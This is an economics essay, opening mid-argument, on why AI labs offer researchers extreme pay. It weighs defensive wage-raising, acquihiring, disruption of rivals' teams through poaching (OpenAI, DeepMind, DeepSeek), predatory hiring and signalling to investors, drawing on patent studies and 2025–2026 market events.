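Both wages depend on *s*, the number of researchers who respond to a higher wage. If *s* were 50 instead of 100, the $2.5 million wage would rise to $3 million and the $1.5 million wage would fall to $1 million. When fewer researchers respond, the stronger of the two forces moves the wage further.

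### When the motive is strong

A firm with large profits to protect and a small research team has the most reason to pay defensively, because it gains a lot when researchers' wages rise and has few researchers to pay. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues think this describes the top American technology companies, which have enormous market values but employ a fairly small share of relevant researchers.

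The motive is also stronger when innovations are small and entry is expensive, since both reduce what an entrant can hope to win. If success is worth $20 million, an extra $1 million in wages raises the required chance of success by five percentage points. The same increase raises it by only half a point if success is worth $200 million, so hardly anyone gives up. In the model, an incumbent therefore has less reason to pay defensively if it expects entrants to be chasing a huge breakthrough.

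Inefficient entrants matter for a similar reason. If many of them barely break even, a small wage increase eliminates a lot of them. The economists also built a larger version of the model, with numbers chosen to match the American economy. When they made highly capable entrants rarer, the premium researchers earn over production workers rose from 12 to 19 percent.

High wages draw more people into the field over time, and the incumbent must then employ even more researchers to keep the wage up. In the larger model, researchers can move between sectors either at once or after a delay. Removing the delayed moves raises the premium from 12 to about 16 percent, which suggests that the prospect of future arrivals holds defensive pay down considerably.

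### What the patent records show

Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues used American patent applications from 1970 to 2019, which cover more than seven million inventors in 132 technical fields, to estimate how strongly researchers respond to better pay. They inferred the payoff to research in each field from how companies' share prices reacted to news of their patents. When the payoff rose by 10 percent, inventors' work in the field rose by only about 1.4 percent, an elasticity of 0.14. The elasticity fell from 0.17 up to 1995 to 0.07 afterwards, perhaps because research has become more specialized and changing fields takes longer. For comparison, they cite a survey of undergraduates that implies an elasticity of 0.74 for the choice of occupation.

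I would trust the direction of these results more than the numbers.

An earlier draft, *Inelastic Supply of Innovators, Monopsony Power, and Creative Destruction* (2024), put the elasticity at 0.05, falling from 0.07 to 0.02. A check using wages instead of patent values gave 2.57 for research occupations, but that estimate is so uncertain that the true figure could be zero. The main estimate also assumes that inventors' pay rises in proportion to the value of their patents. If companies keep most of that value, inventors may look unresponsive because they don't receive it.

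The economists then found that when listed incumbents spent more on research, fewer new firms appeared in the same industry over the next five years and the industry's productivity grew more slowly. Both relationships were stronger in industries where the supply of researchers responded little to pay in the short run, as the model predicts. Companies that spent more on research also stayed listed longer.

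These are correlations, and they involve research spending, not wages. A company that spends heavily on research may make better products, which would also discourage entrants and help it survive. The comparison between industries is a better test, but it gives mixed results. When the economists measured how supply responds over ten years instead of one, the pattern for firm entry reversed. They infer that incumbents react to short-run conditions. The reversal could also mean that the short-run measure reflects some other difference between industries.

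In *Does Monopsony Matter for Innovation?*, Lehr (2026) interprets an unresponsive supply of inventors in the opposite way. Lehr estimates that the average listed American firm would lose about 26 percent of its inventors if it cut their wages by 10 percent. For firms with larger research staffs, the estimate implies a loss of only about 15 percent, which gives them considerable power to underpay, while smaller firms have almost none. Lehr concludes that large firms hold inventors' wages down and hire too few of them. Lehr measures movement between firms, whereas the other study measures movement between fields. Neither study directly measures whether the defensive markup is larger than the monopsony markdown, and an unresponsive supply would magnify both.

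Somewhat more direct evidence suggests that incumbents pay for something besides output. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's *Where Have All the "Creative Talents" Gone* (2023), inventors hired by an incumbent instead of a young firm earn 12.6 percent more, while their innovative output falls by 6 to 11 percent. Promotion into management doesn't explain the difference. Incumbents may be hiring defensively, or large firms may give inventors work that patents measure poorly.

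A working paper by Shaolong Wu and Zefan Qian makes a similar argument about AI researchers, claiming that large incumbents keep some of them idle. *Gotta Catch ’Em All?*, a post on the competition-policy blog Truth on the Market, objects that the paper's data show only that one group of software firms kept more skilled employees after the Supreme Court weakened those firms' patent protection.

### From one offer to everybody's pay

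The model assumes a single wage for all researchers, whereas AI labs negotiate with people individually. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) links publications to American employment records for 42,000 AI researchers. In industry, inflation-adjusted pay for the top 1 percent rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021. The 2021 figure is more than ten times average pay in the field. The data end before the extreme offers began.

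Individual negotiation makes it cheaper for a lab to overpay, because it can give one recruit $200 million without giving everyone else a raise. But its rivals can also negotiate individually, paying more only to the people they are in danger of losing. The offer raises rivals' costs in general only if other researchers use it to bargain for more. OpenAI's changes to its pay after losing staff to Meta suggest this can happen, but it is less likely if everyone regards the recruit as a special case.

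A company that wanted to raise pay across the market would presumably want its offers known. Meta instead played its offers down, as a company with thousands of other employees to pay might well do. The markdown in the equation is the cost of paying all of those employees more, and it can be large. At Anthropic, a 10 percent raise for everyone would have cost about $170 million in the third quarter of 2026.

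Higher pay may not keep many AI companies out either, because computing costs them much more than salaries, and an investor willing to finance the computing is unlikely to be put off by the salaries. Suppose the entrant in the earlier example also had to spend $9 million on computing, which would make salaries a tenth of its costs, about the same share as at Anthropic. Raising the researcher's wage from $1 million to $2 million would then raise the required chance of success from 50 to 55 percent. Without the computing bill, the same raise doubled the required chance from 5 to 10 percent.

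Rising pay for researchers most affects firms trying to reach the frontier without experienced staff. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) argued that new entrants would have to fill some roles by hiring from the market leaders, and that higher pay could not quickly produce more qualified people because the expertise takes years to acquire. The paper also pointed out that many more engineers can build systems somewhat behind the frontier, so a company content to do that could avoid much of the increase in pay.

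The doubt about whether Meta is a dominant firm matters here too, because in the model only the incumbent pays more than it has to. Even if Meta's advertising business qualifies, it is implausible that Meta could protect that business by making researchers more expensive for companies as rich as Google.

The effects in this research are far too small to account for extreme offers. In the larger model, reducing the elasticity from 0.17 to 0.07 raises the research premium from 12 to 18.4 percent, which makes researchers' pay about 6 percent higher relative to production workers' pay. An effect of that size could matter for a lab's total wage bill, but it can't explain why one person gets fifty times as much as a colleague.

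### Buying a start-up to keep pay down

Strategic hiring can also lower pay. *Acquihiring for Monopsony Power* (Bar-Isaac, Johnson and Nocke, 2024) shows why a large company might buy a start-up for its staff instead of offering them jobs. Buying the start-up removes the other employer that would have bid for them.

Suppose a researcher's work is worth $10 million to her start-up and would be worth $14 million to a large company. She would give up $2 million in pay to stay at the start-up because she enjoys working there, and neither employer can pay her less than $1 million. If the large company tries to hire her directly, the start-up will offer up to $10 million to keep her, so the company has to pay $12 million, which leaves it with a gain of $2 million.

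If the large company buys the start-up instead, it has to pay the owners the $9 million they would have made by keeping her at the minimum wage. It can then pay her $1 million, because nobody else is bidding. It spends $10 million and comes out $4 million ahead, while she gets $1 million instead of $12 million. She is even worse off than if the large company had never appeared, because she would have earned the same wage in a job she preferred.

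In this example, a newspaper could truthfully report that the company had spent $10 million to get one researcher, although $9 million went to the start-up's owners. A founder with shares would get some of that $9 million, but an ordinary employee might get none. The price of an acquihire is therefore a poor guide to what the people involved earn.

The result holds only if very few employers can make full use of the researcher. Bar-Isaac and colleagues note that competition from other potential buyers would weaken the motive. A famous AI researcher whose start-up Meta bought could still seek a job at OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, so Meta couldn't pay her the minimum for long. The model better fits less famous employees with specialized skills.

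Large technology companies have tried to hold pay down. In the late 2000s, Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe were well placed to make engineers more expensive for everyone else. Instead, they agreed not to recruit one another's employees, while continuing to recruit from smaller firms. They later paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit over the agreement.

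## Hiring to disrupt a rival's team

No-poaching agreements also spare companies from having to defend their staff against one another's offers. An offer from a competitor can distract managers, push up pay and unsettle a team, sometimes without anyone accepting it. *Disruption value* is what the bidder gains from this disorder and extra cost. It comes mostly from the effects on the people who stay, whereas denial value comes from depriving the rival of the recruit's work.

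When a senior researcher leaves, her colleagues lose someone who could tell them why an old experiment failed or settle an argument about what to try next. Much of her knowledge is unwritten. Managers also have to spend time persuading other people to stay, and the company may raise pay for many who had no plans to leave. Her departure may lead others to leave, because a team is less attractive to work on without its leader and she may recommend her friends to her new employer.

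One departure can lead to others, and the total can grow quickly. If each departure causes *r* more on average, and *r* is less than 1, a single departure leads to an average total of 1/(1 − *r*), including the first. Ten initial departures become 12.5 if *r* is 0.2, and 20 if it is 0.5. Nobody seems to have measured *r* for AI labs, and doing so would be hard. In the summer of 2025, according to the AI news site The Decoder, Apple lost Ruoming Pang and three of his colleagues to Meta within about a month. Pang's move may have drawn the others, but Meta was recruiting many people at once, so they may each have decided separately.

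### What a refused offer can cost

Suppose a company offers $100 million to each of ten researchers at a rival, and one accepts. The rival, worried about losing more staff, gives 200 people $2 million each to stay. The bidder spends $100 million and the rival spends $400 million, partly in response to the nine refused offers, which cost the bidder nothing.

The bidder gains from the rival's $400 million only if spending it makes the rival a weaker competitor. To break even, the bidder would have to gain 25 cents from every dollar the rival spent if the recruit's own work were worth nothing to it, or 5 cents if her work were worth $80 million. Disruption could therefore tip the decision about someone the bidder nearly wanted to hire at that price anyway, but it seems much less likely to justify the whole $100 million.

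Even 5 cents may be optimistic, because if the rival pays its staff in shares, the cost falls on its owners and may not reduce its research budget. If those shares vest over several years, the bidder would also have to pay more to hire the 200 people later.

The bidder must also be ready to pay everyone who says yes. If all ten accept, it owes $1 billion. Even if each researcher has a one-in-ten chance of accepting, there is about a 26 percent chance that at least two will. If each person's work is worth $80 million to the bidder, it loses $20 million on every acceptance. It could limit this risk by making the offers one at a time with short deadlines, but then fewer people at the rival would be weighing an offer at once.

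The offers can also hurt the company making them. Amy Anton, a recruiter, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that public contests for expensive recruits can leave existing staff feeling undervalued, and that Meta might have trouble keeping people. The recruits may also disappoint. In a Fortune commentary (2025), Sonnenfeld and Tian recall that Yahoo hired Henrique de Castro from Google for about $60 million and that he lasted little more than a year.

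### OpenAI in the summer of 2025

OpenAI's response to Meta's recruiting is the best-documented case of this kind of disruption. In late June 2025, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, wrote to staff that he felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something." He wrote that he, Altman and other leaders were working "around the clock to talk to those with offers", and that the company was "recalibrating comp", or reviewing its pay. Wired obtained the memo, and The Decoder's *After Meta's recruiting push, OpenAI tries to retain talent* describes it.

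Seven other executives added messages urging staff to talk to their managers if Meta approached them. One told people to resist "ridiculous exploding offers", which expire after a short time. If Chen and these seven spent half their time on retention for a month, OpenAI lost four person-months of senior management time. The true figure could easily be higher or lower, but a company can't quickly make up that time by hiring.

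Chen also wrote that he would not keep people "at the price of fairness to others." A company with this concern can give raises only to people who have outside offers, which gives everyone else a reason to get one, or it can give raises more widely and pay a lot to people who would have stayed anyway. The memo doesn't show how much OpenAI eventually spent, so the $400 million in the example above is only an illustration.

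Entrepreneur's *‘I’ll Fight to Keep Every One of You’* reported eight departures from OpenAI to Meta in two weeks, and eWEEK soon put the number at nine or more. Those who left included Shengjia Zhao, Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi and Hongyu Ren, who had worked on important models such as o1, o3 and GPT-4.1. A colleague who stayed called their departure a "huge loss" in a post he later deleted. Altman told staff that Meta had missed its top choices and "had to go quite far down their list." Neither assessment is neutral, since Altman had an obvious reason to play down the losses and the colleague was upset about losing his friends.

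OpenAI also mostly shut down for a week, after reports of staff working up to 80 hours a week. Adam Goldberg, a product manager at OpenAI, said the company had already planned the break, though Gizmodo called it a "strategic retreat" in the war for talent. If the break was already planned, the lost week should not be counted as damage from Meta's offers. But another executive warned that Meta would use the break to press people into quick decisions.

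Most of the people Meta approached may have refused. Chen said on a podcast in December 2025 that Meta had tried to recruit half of his direct reports and that all of them had turned it down, according to Roytburg (2025), in *Inside Silicon Valley's 'soup wars'*. A bidder also risks retaliation. By then Chen was recruiting from Meta, and after hearing that Mark Zuckerberg had delivered homemade soup to researchers, he began delivering soup from a Korean restaurant to the people he wanted to hire. Pang, one of Meta's most expensive recruits, left for OpenAI a few months later.

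None of this shows that Meta meant to disrupt OpenAI. The managers would have lost the same time, and the pay review would still have happened, if Meta had only wanted good researchers. According to Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta Is Poaching AI Talent With $100 Million Pay Packages*, commentators on a Bloomberg podcast speculated that Zuckerberg was using Meta's cash to starve competitors of talent. That describes keeping researchers from rivals more than disrupting the rivals' teams. OpenAI's executives also had a reason to portray Meta as a predator, because they wanted their staff to feel loyal.

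### What people lose when a colleague goes

Ordinary departures don't reliably show how much losing someone hurts a team. People often leave because a project is already going badly, and its failure then looks like a result of their leaving. Economists avoid this problem by studying sudden deaths, which are unrelated to how the work was going.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active in research. They followed 5,267 of the scientists' coauthors at American medical schools and matched nearly all of them with similar researchers whose own star collaborator had not died. They compared how the two groups' publications changed, giving more weight to papers in highly cited journals. The coauthors' output fell 5 to 8 percent and did not recover.

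Each star had 47 of these coauthors on average, so their combined loss was roughly the output of two to four of them, on top of the loss of the star's own work. Output fell more steeply for coauthors who worked on topics similar to the star's. It did not fall significantly more steeply for close or recent collaborators, and the typical pair had not published together for about nine years. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the coauthors had mainly lost a source of ideas, because losing the star's labor would not explain a permanent decline among people who no longer worked with the star.

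Inventors in companies are closer to AI researchers than medical professors are. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2015), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, used American tax and patent records to study the premature deaths of 4,714 inventors. Eight years after an inventor died, former collaborators earned 4 percent less and produced 15 percent fewer citation-weighted patents than expected had the inventor lived. In the published version, Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018) report that close-knit teams account for the effect. Long-time collaborators become more valuable to each other, and a survivor can't quickly rebuild that with someone new.

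They also ruled out disruption of the firm as the main cause. This suggests that most of the harm falls on a few close collaborators rather than the whole company. If a departing researcher has five close collaborators and each becomes 15 percent less productive, the rival loses the equivalent of three quarters of one person. That is a small loss for a lab with thousands of employees, unless those five are in charge of the next model.

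The harm also builds up slowly. In the study of scientists, the decline grew each year and became statistically significant only after three or four years, perhaps because colleagues were still using the star's last ideas and had existing grants. A lab that loses someone halfway through training a model could suffer much sooner. But if the harm came mainly from losing that person's ideas, the lab would have plenty of time to find another source of ideas.

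Unlike a researcher who dies, one who moves to Meta can stay in touch with her old colleagues, though she shouldn't tell them much about her work. But her resignation can make them wonder whether they should leave too, which a death usually doesn't.

Baghai, Silva and Ye found in *Teams and Bankruptcy* that inventors who depended on their teams produced fewer and less influential patents after their employer went bankrupt. But inventors who had worked together often moved to the same new firm, and those who did became more productive. A bidder that wants output therefore has good reason to hire a group. Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, who had worked together at Google DeepMind and then helped set up OpenAI's Zurich office, all went to Meta. A bidder that cared only about disruption might do better to take one person from each of three teams, since more of the researchers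 who stayed would lose a close collaborator.

### Departures and delays in 2026

Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, should have been easy to disrupt, because a small company has few people to cover for those who leave. At first its staff turned down Meta's offers, but Стаценко reports in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* that a third of the team had left by November 2026, some for Meta.

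Poaching did not cause all of these losses. *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Weng, a co-founder, stepped down in July 2026 because of stress and illness and rejoined OpenAI within days. In June, Murati had previewed the company's new "interaction models", according to *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (Dina, 2026), and by November the company was preparing to raise $5 billion at a valuation of up to $40 billion. It might have released more, and sooner, with its original team, but anyone who hoped to close it by hiring its staff had not succeeded.

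Google DeepMind had a worse year. In a single week in June, Noam Shazeer, a leader of its Gemini models, left for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left for Anthropic. Two of Jumper's colleagues from AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, also went to Anthropic. Google had promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June but still hadn't released it in early August. Axios, as relayed by 万, attributed the delay partly to low morale and the loss of staff.

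The timing suggests that the departures were not the original cause of the delays. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that three DeepMind engineers blamed the delays on a failure to prioritize coding. One of them dated the mistake to the summer of 2025, when Google was busy protecting its search traffic and competing with OpenAI's chatbot. Reuters' *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle* (2026) reports that co-founder Sergey Brin was already urging hundreds of employees to move faster by April 2026. Shazeer and Jumper left two months later.

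The delays may have caused some of the departures. Employees told Nolan that people were leaving because of aggressive poaching, frustration at being behind, and the chance to get shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. *谷歌AI人事动荡* (肖, 2026) traces both the delays and the departures to long-running conflict inside Google, where DeepMind had to compete with the cloud business and other divisions for resources. If that is right, the delays and departures would have appeared together even without poaching.

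In August, four more senior people left, including chief scientist Jeff Dean and another Gemini leader, Oriol Vinyals. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind shakeup* that they founded a start-up called Discovery Loop. No competitor had hired them, and Google's parent company invested in the start-up. DeepMind still lost their experience, a reminder that a lab can be greatly disrupted without a rival planning it.

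Outside bidding for DeepMind's staff most clearly affected pay. One engineer described large retention and equity bonuses for some staff, as well as an earlier round of raises when Meta was making offers.

The Chinese company DeepSeek has lost researchers from nearly every important line of its research. Since the second half of 2025, Wang Bingxuan, a central author of its first language model, has gone to Tencent, and Luo Fuli, a main contributor to V3, has gone to Xiaomi for a salary of around 10 million yuan. ByteDance hired Guo Daya. 万 counts departures from work on base models, reasoning, multimodal models and text recognition, and quotes a recruiter at another AI company who said hiring now resembled ransacking a house.

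Yet DeepSeek finished its V4 model. Its technical report lists nearly 300 authors and marks ten core researchers as having left, a little over 3 percent of the total. That percentage probably understates the loss, since the ten were unusually important, but the others were evidently able to continue without them.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, nevertheless said that the company's biggest risk was failing to keep its team stable, and that much of what it was doing was meant to prevent this. Liang said a recent fundraising had reduced the risk considerably because employees now held a good number of share options. As at OpenAI and Google, the most visible damage was the cost of keeping the employees who stayed.

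### When hiring pays only if the rival quits

The labs in these cases all survived. Disruption would be worth far more to a bidder if it drove a competitor out of the market. *Employee Poaching, Predatory Hiring, and Covenants Not to Compete* (Kim, 2007) works out when a company would hire someone for that reason. Companies have accused competitors of this in court, as when the software company SAP alleged that Siebel had hired 27 of its key employees to damage it.

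In the model, an established firm competes with an entrant that depends on one key employee. The established firm can offer her a higher wage, and the entrant can match it. If she leaves, the entrant must either continue with a less suitable replacement or quit.

*Predatory hiring* usually means acquiring talent to deny it to a competitor and not to use it. Kim defines it by profit instead: hiring is predatory if it would lose money unless the rival quit. In symbols, this means that

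*S* − *w* < *D* − *w*₀

Here *S* is what the established firm would earn before wages if it hired her and the entrant stayed in business, and *w* is the wage it must offer her. If it didn't try to hire her, it would earn *D* before wages and pay its own employee the ordinary wage, *w*₀. Kim calls any other successful poaching competitive, even if the entrant leaves the market as a result.

Suppose that without poaching, the established firm earns $40 million before pay and the entrant earns $20 million, and that the ordinary wage is $1 million. The entrant could not make a profit with a replacement, so it will pay up to $20 million to keep its researcher. The established firm must therefore offer $20 million to hire her away.

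Suppose the established firm earns $65 million if the entrant then quits the market and $50 million if it stays. After paying her $20 million, the firm keeps $45 million or $30 million, compared with $39 million from not hiring her. Hiring her is profitable only if the entrant quits, so it is predatory. If she were so well suited to the established firm that it would earn $60 million even against a surviving entrant, it would keep $40 million and want to hire her either way.

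In Kim's model, predatory hiring can become less common as the employee becomes harder to replace. Losing her then hurts the entrant more even if it survives, so hiring her is more often profitable even if the entrant stays in the market, and Kim counts those hires as competitive rather than predatory.

An entrant that can't tell how much the employee is worth to the established firm may take a very high offer as a sign that she will make that firm a formidable competitor. It may then leave the market when it could have made a profit by staying. In this version of the model, predatory hiring can occur even where it would not if the entrant knew her value to that firm. An extreme offer could therefore work partly by intimidating the entrant, but only if the established firm actually pays the wage.

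Kim points out that pay far above what an employee's skills seem to justify is consistent with both kinds of poaching, so a huge wage alone can't show that a bidder is trying to drive a rival out.

The model applies only if the rival can't survive without the person. That could be true of a young start-up that hasn't raised much money, but OpenAI and Google can lose several famous researchers and still afford to replace them. A bidder might welcome slowing either company by a few months, but it couldn't expect to earn monopoly profits afterwards.

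## Hiring to impress investors

A very high wage may frighten a small rival if the rival takes it as a sign of how good the researcher is. It may impress investors for the same reason, and they then value the company more highly.

Investors have trouble judging AI research because labs keep their most promising results secret, and few fund managers could evaluate them anyway. But most would recognise the name of a Nobel laureate. If investors treat famous names as evidence that a lab's research is good, the lab may pay researchers for their fame as well as their work.

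### How a good opinion becomes money

Suppose a start-up is really worth $10 billion and wants to raise $2 billion by selling new shares. Investors who value it correctly will get a sixth of the company, because their $2 billion makes it worth $12 billion.

Now suppose the company first hires a famous researcher whose work will add nothing, and investors raise their valuation to $12 billion because of her. The same $2 billion buys only a seventh of the company. The original owners gain if she costs less than about $333 million. At that price, the company is really worth $11.67 billion after the sale, and their six sevenths is worth $10 billion, the same as if they had never hired her.

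The new investors pay for this, since they have bought a seventh of a company worth less than they think. If her work did add the $2 billion they expect, nobody would lose, but the value of her work alone would then justify her pay.

A large public company gains less directly. When its share price rises, it can pay employees and buy other companies with fewer shares. It may also be raising money. Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised $141 billion in debt and equity between October 2025 and June 2026, according to Quartz (2026). Alphabet was worth about $4.3 trillion at the time, so a hire that raised its value by a hundredth of a percent would have added $430 million, more than Matt Deitke's whole package at Meta. A change that small would be impossible to detect in the share price.

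### When an expensive hire tells investors something

In the 1970s, the economist Michael Spence explained how an expensive or difficult action can reveal a quality that outsiders can't see. His example was education. Employers can learn from a degree that someone is able, even if the person learned nothing useful, as long as less able people find it harder to get one. If everyone found it equally easy, everyone would get a degree and employers would learn nothing from it.

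The same condition applies to labs. Suppose a star researcher costs $250 million. Her work is worth $150 million at a strong lab, which has good colleagues and plenty of chips, but only $50 million at a weak one. Hiring her is a net loss of $100 million for the strong lab and $200 million for the weak one. If impressing investors is worth $150 million to either lab, only the strong lab will hire her, so investors are right to be impressed.

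If looking strong to investors is worth $300 million, both labs will hire stars, and investors will no longer be able to tell the labs apart. Neither lab then gains from looking strong, but each may keep paying for stars because a lab without them would look weak.

A rich company that has fallen behind is especially likely to make large offers that are poor evidence of its research strength. It has a lot to gain from reassuring investors, and it can afford the pay. Meta could have made its 2025 offers whether its research was strong or weak. The offers mostly showed that Meta had a lot of money, which investors could already see in its accounts.

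High pay might even count against the lab. A researcher with several offers will probably want more money to join a weaker lab, so investors who knew her pay should be more impressed by a lab that hired her for less. Her decision to join may be better evidence of the lab's strength than her pay is, because she can question its staff and understand their answers.

### Alphabet's shares in the summer of 2026

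Google DeepMind lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and John Jumper to Anthropic in June 2026, and their departures offer some evidence of how much shareholders care about well-known researchers. Shazeer, who co-invented the transformer design behind today's chatbots, announced his move first. Jumper announced his a few days later, on Friday, June 19, when American markets were closed.

On Monday, Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 7 percent. They closed down 5.1 percent, according to Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026). Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told reporters that the departures raised concern that Google was "losing the war for talent at the frontier of AI." The Chinese technology site 钛媒体 blamed the whole fall on the loss of the two men, under the headline *谷歌一夜蒸发15000亿，只因失去了两个人* (roughly, "Google lost 1.5 trillion yuan overnight, just because it lost two people").

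But other large technology companies fell too. In Reuters' *U.S. tech megacaps slide as SpaceX extends slump, AI expense concerns grow* (2026), the fund manager David Wagner called the drop "more of a broader sector pullback" caused by anxiety about spending on AI infrastructure. Alphabet had other bad news. StockStory's *Why Alphabet (GOOGL) Shares Are Getting Obliterated Today* (2026) reports that a California court refused Google and YouTube a new trial after a jury found that their platforms were designed to be addictive for young users. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had also said in an interview published on Sunday that AI was becoming a commodity.

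| Date in 2026 | News about people | Other news | Alphabet's shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 22 | Jumper leaving; Shazeer's exit announced the week before | Worry about AI spending; court ruling; SpaceX slump | Down 5.1% at the close | Amazon down 4.8%, Microsoft 3.2%, Meta 2.3%; S&P 500 down 0.4% |
| July 23 | No major departure in the coverage | Higher capital spending; negative cash flow; wider market fall | Down more than 7% | Index of seven large technology companies, including Alphabet, down 4.8% |
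| August 5 | Jeff Dean and three colleagues leaving; Demis Hassabis changing jobs | Flagship Gemini model still late | Down 4% after the news | Not given |

Economists try to separate such causes with an *event study*, which compares how a share price moved with how it would probably have moved without the news. Other companies' shares give a rough estimate of the latter. On June 22, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta fell 3.4 percent on average. Alphabet fell 1.7 percentage points more, or about $70 billion in market value. Compared with the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, the extra fall is 4.7 points, or about $200 billion. Compared with Amazon alone, it is 0.3 points, or about $14 billion.

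Even $14 billion would be more than fifty times Deitke's package. But a difference that small relative to Alphabet's value could easily be due to chance or Alphabet's other problems. Alphabet owned about 5 percent of SpaceX, according to Kaohoon International's *Alphabet Sinks 5% Following AI Talent Loss and SpaceX Investment Decline*, and SpaceX's shares fell 16 percent that day. If SpaceX had been worth $2 trillion, Alphabet's stake would have lost about $16 billion, enough to explain the whole gap with Amazon. However, investors had known about Shazeer's departure since the previous week, so Monday's prices may not reflect their full reaction to it.

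The August fall is even harder to interpret. Cai, in *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role*, reports that Alphabet's shares fell 4 percent after it announced that Dean and three colleagues were leaving and that Hassabis would no longer run DeepMind. Investors could have been reacting to Dean's departure, the change of management, or the impression that something was wrong at a lab whose main model was already late.

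I think the departures probably did hurt Alphabet's share price in both months, but I wouldn't put a number on it.

Even a precise number wouldn't measure investor value, because shareholders may have expected DeepMind's research to suffer. Shazeer helped lead Gemini and would have known how well it was going, so they may also have taken his departure as a bad sign about the project, even if Google could easily replace him.

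Analysts also disagreed about whether the market was right. In *Alphabet*, the investment research firm Morningstar kept its estimate of a share's value at $433, about a quarter above the market price, and called the fall a buying opportunity. It cited Google's own chips, cloud business and popular products, which Google still had after Jumper left. Alphabet also had a stake in Jumper's new employer. According to Fortune (2026), paper gains on Anthropic and SpaceX made up 69 percent of Alphabet's $112 billion profit in the second quarter.

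These cases are also better evidence about keeping researchers than about hiring them. Shareholders may be more alarmed when a famous researcher leaves than pleased when one arrives. OpenAI and Anthropic weren't publicly traded in June, so no daily share price showed what investors thought the two companies had gained.

### Shareholders who dislike spending

Alphabet's shares fell more in July because of its spending than they had in June because of departures. On July 23 they lost more than 7 percent after the company raised its planned capital spending for 2026 to as much as $205 billion and reported negative free cash flow for the first time since it went public in 2004. They fell even though cloud revenue had grown 82 percent, well above forecasts. *Big Tech earnings slam into a market in revolt over AI spending* (Wittenstein and Vlastelica, 2026) quotes Jason Lemire, an investment manager,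 as saying that shareholders used to welcome more capital spending but "now it is the less the better."

Spending wasn't the only cause of this fall either. Peers notes in *Wall Street Sends Google a Message* that the entire stock market sold off that day, presumably because of rising oil prices and the war with Iran, though Alphabet was among the worst hit.

One extreme offer hardly affects total spending, so a company trying to please such shareholders might still make one. Deitke's $250 million, spread over four years, would be 0.03 percent a year of Alphabet's planned $205 billion in capital spending. Shareholders could object to that spending and still like the hire. They are more likely to object to the hire if they see it as a sign that the company is about to spend even more on chips.

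Apple and Meta provide weak evidence that hiring famous researchers doesn't drive share prices. Apple let Ruoming Pang go to Meta and has mostly relied on other companies' models, yet by late July 2026 its shares had risen 23 percent that year, while Meta's had fallen 9.8 percent. The evidence is weak because many things besides AI researchers affect both companies, and Pang had already left Meta by then. But Meta's expensive recruits were evidently not enough to prevent the fall in its shares.

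Something similar seems to be true in China. Tencent hired Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, as its chief AI scientist in late 2025, and later put him in charge of all its basic model development. Yet 万 observes that the stock market values Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu only slightly more for their AI work, though they spend heavily on it. Investors have been keener on companies that work only on AI.

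### Start-ups with nothing to sell

A researcher's ability to attract investors should matter most to a start-up with no product, because investors have little except its people to judge it by. The start-up also needs their money to survive, while Meta can pay its researchers out of advertising profits.

Lin Junyang led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models until March 2026 and started a company two months later. According to 万, its first funding round valued it at $2 billion, although it had no product, revenue or announced name. Two venture capital firms each invested $100 million, and Tencent added $20 million. 万 also describes a former ByteDance intern whom the company had dismissed for sabotaging training runs. Investors valued his start-up at $200 million, apparently caring more about his technical ability than about whether he would be good to work with.

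The American examples are larger. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, was valued at tens of billions of dollars before it had a product, and Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab at more than $10 billion before it released one. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams* explains that both companies, like DeepSeek, claimed to be set apart mainly by their talent rather than their computing power. A year earlier, investors had expected the cost of computing to leave only five serious competitors.

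As a venture capital firm, Sequoia has an interest in how people value start-ups. But its account agrees with that of 万, who writes that investors now look first at who the founder is and are buying the person, not the project.

These investors may be right. Lin had led a project whose models had more than a billion downloads, which is good evidence that he can build another one. A high valuation before any product shows that investors will pay for a person's record, but not that they overpay for it.

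The valuations can also raise pay at other labs, because they increase what a researcher can get by leaving. If investors would value her new company at $2 billion and she kept 40 percent of it, her shares would be worth $800 million on paper. Even if she discounted this by three quarters, because the company may fail and she can't sell the shares for years, starting it would be worth $200 million to her. A lab that wants her to stay would have to offer about that much, unless she would much rather not run a company.

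This may help explain why the largest reported offer went to Andrew Tulloch, who had already co-founded a start-up, Thinking Machines Lab. A co-founder with 5 percent of a company worth $10 billion would have $500 million in shares on paper, and would want a lot of money to give them up. Tulloch's stake isn't public. Meta would still have had to think he was worth the price, but the price would have depended partly on how highly venture capitalists valued the start-up.

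### Whose beliefs the pay reveals

An employer that hires a researcher to impress investors shows what it believes about investors. Suppose a chief executive thinks AGI is fifty years away but that investors expect it in five. She may make a famous researcher an offer because investors will put more money into her company if he accepts. The offer would be good evidence that she thinks investors are excited about AI, but no evidence that she shares their excitement.

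The investors don't have to expect AGI either. An investor may only want to sell the shares next year to someone more optimistic, or may think, as Morningstar does about Alphabet, that AI will make money through advertising and cloud computing. Sequoia refers to the size of the "perceived AI prize", which leaves open whether the perception is correct.

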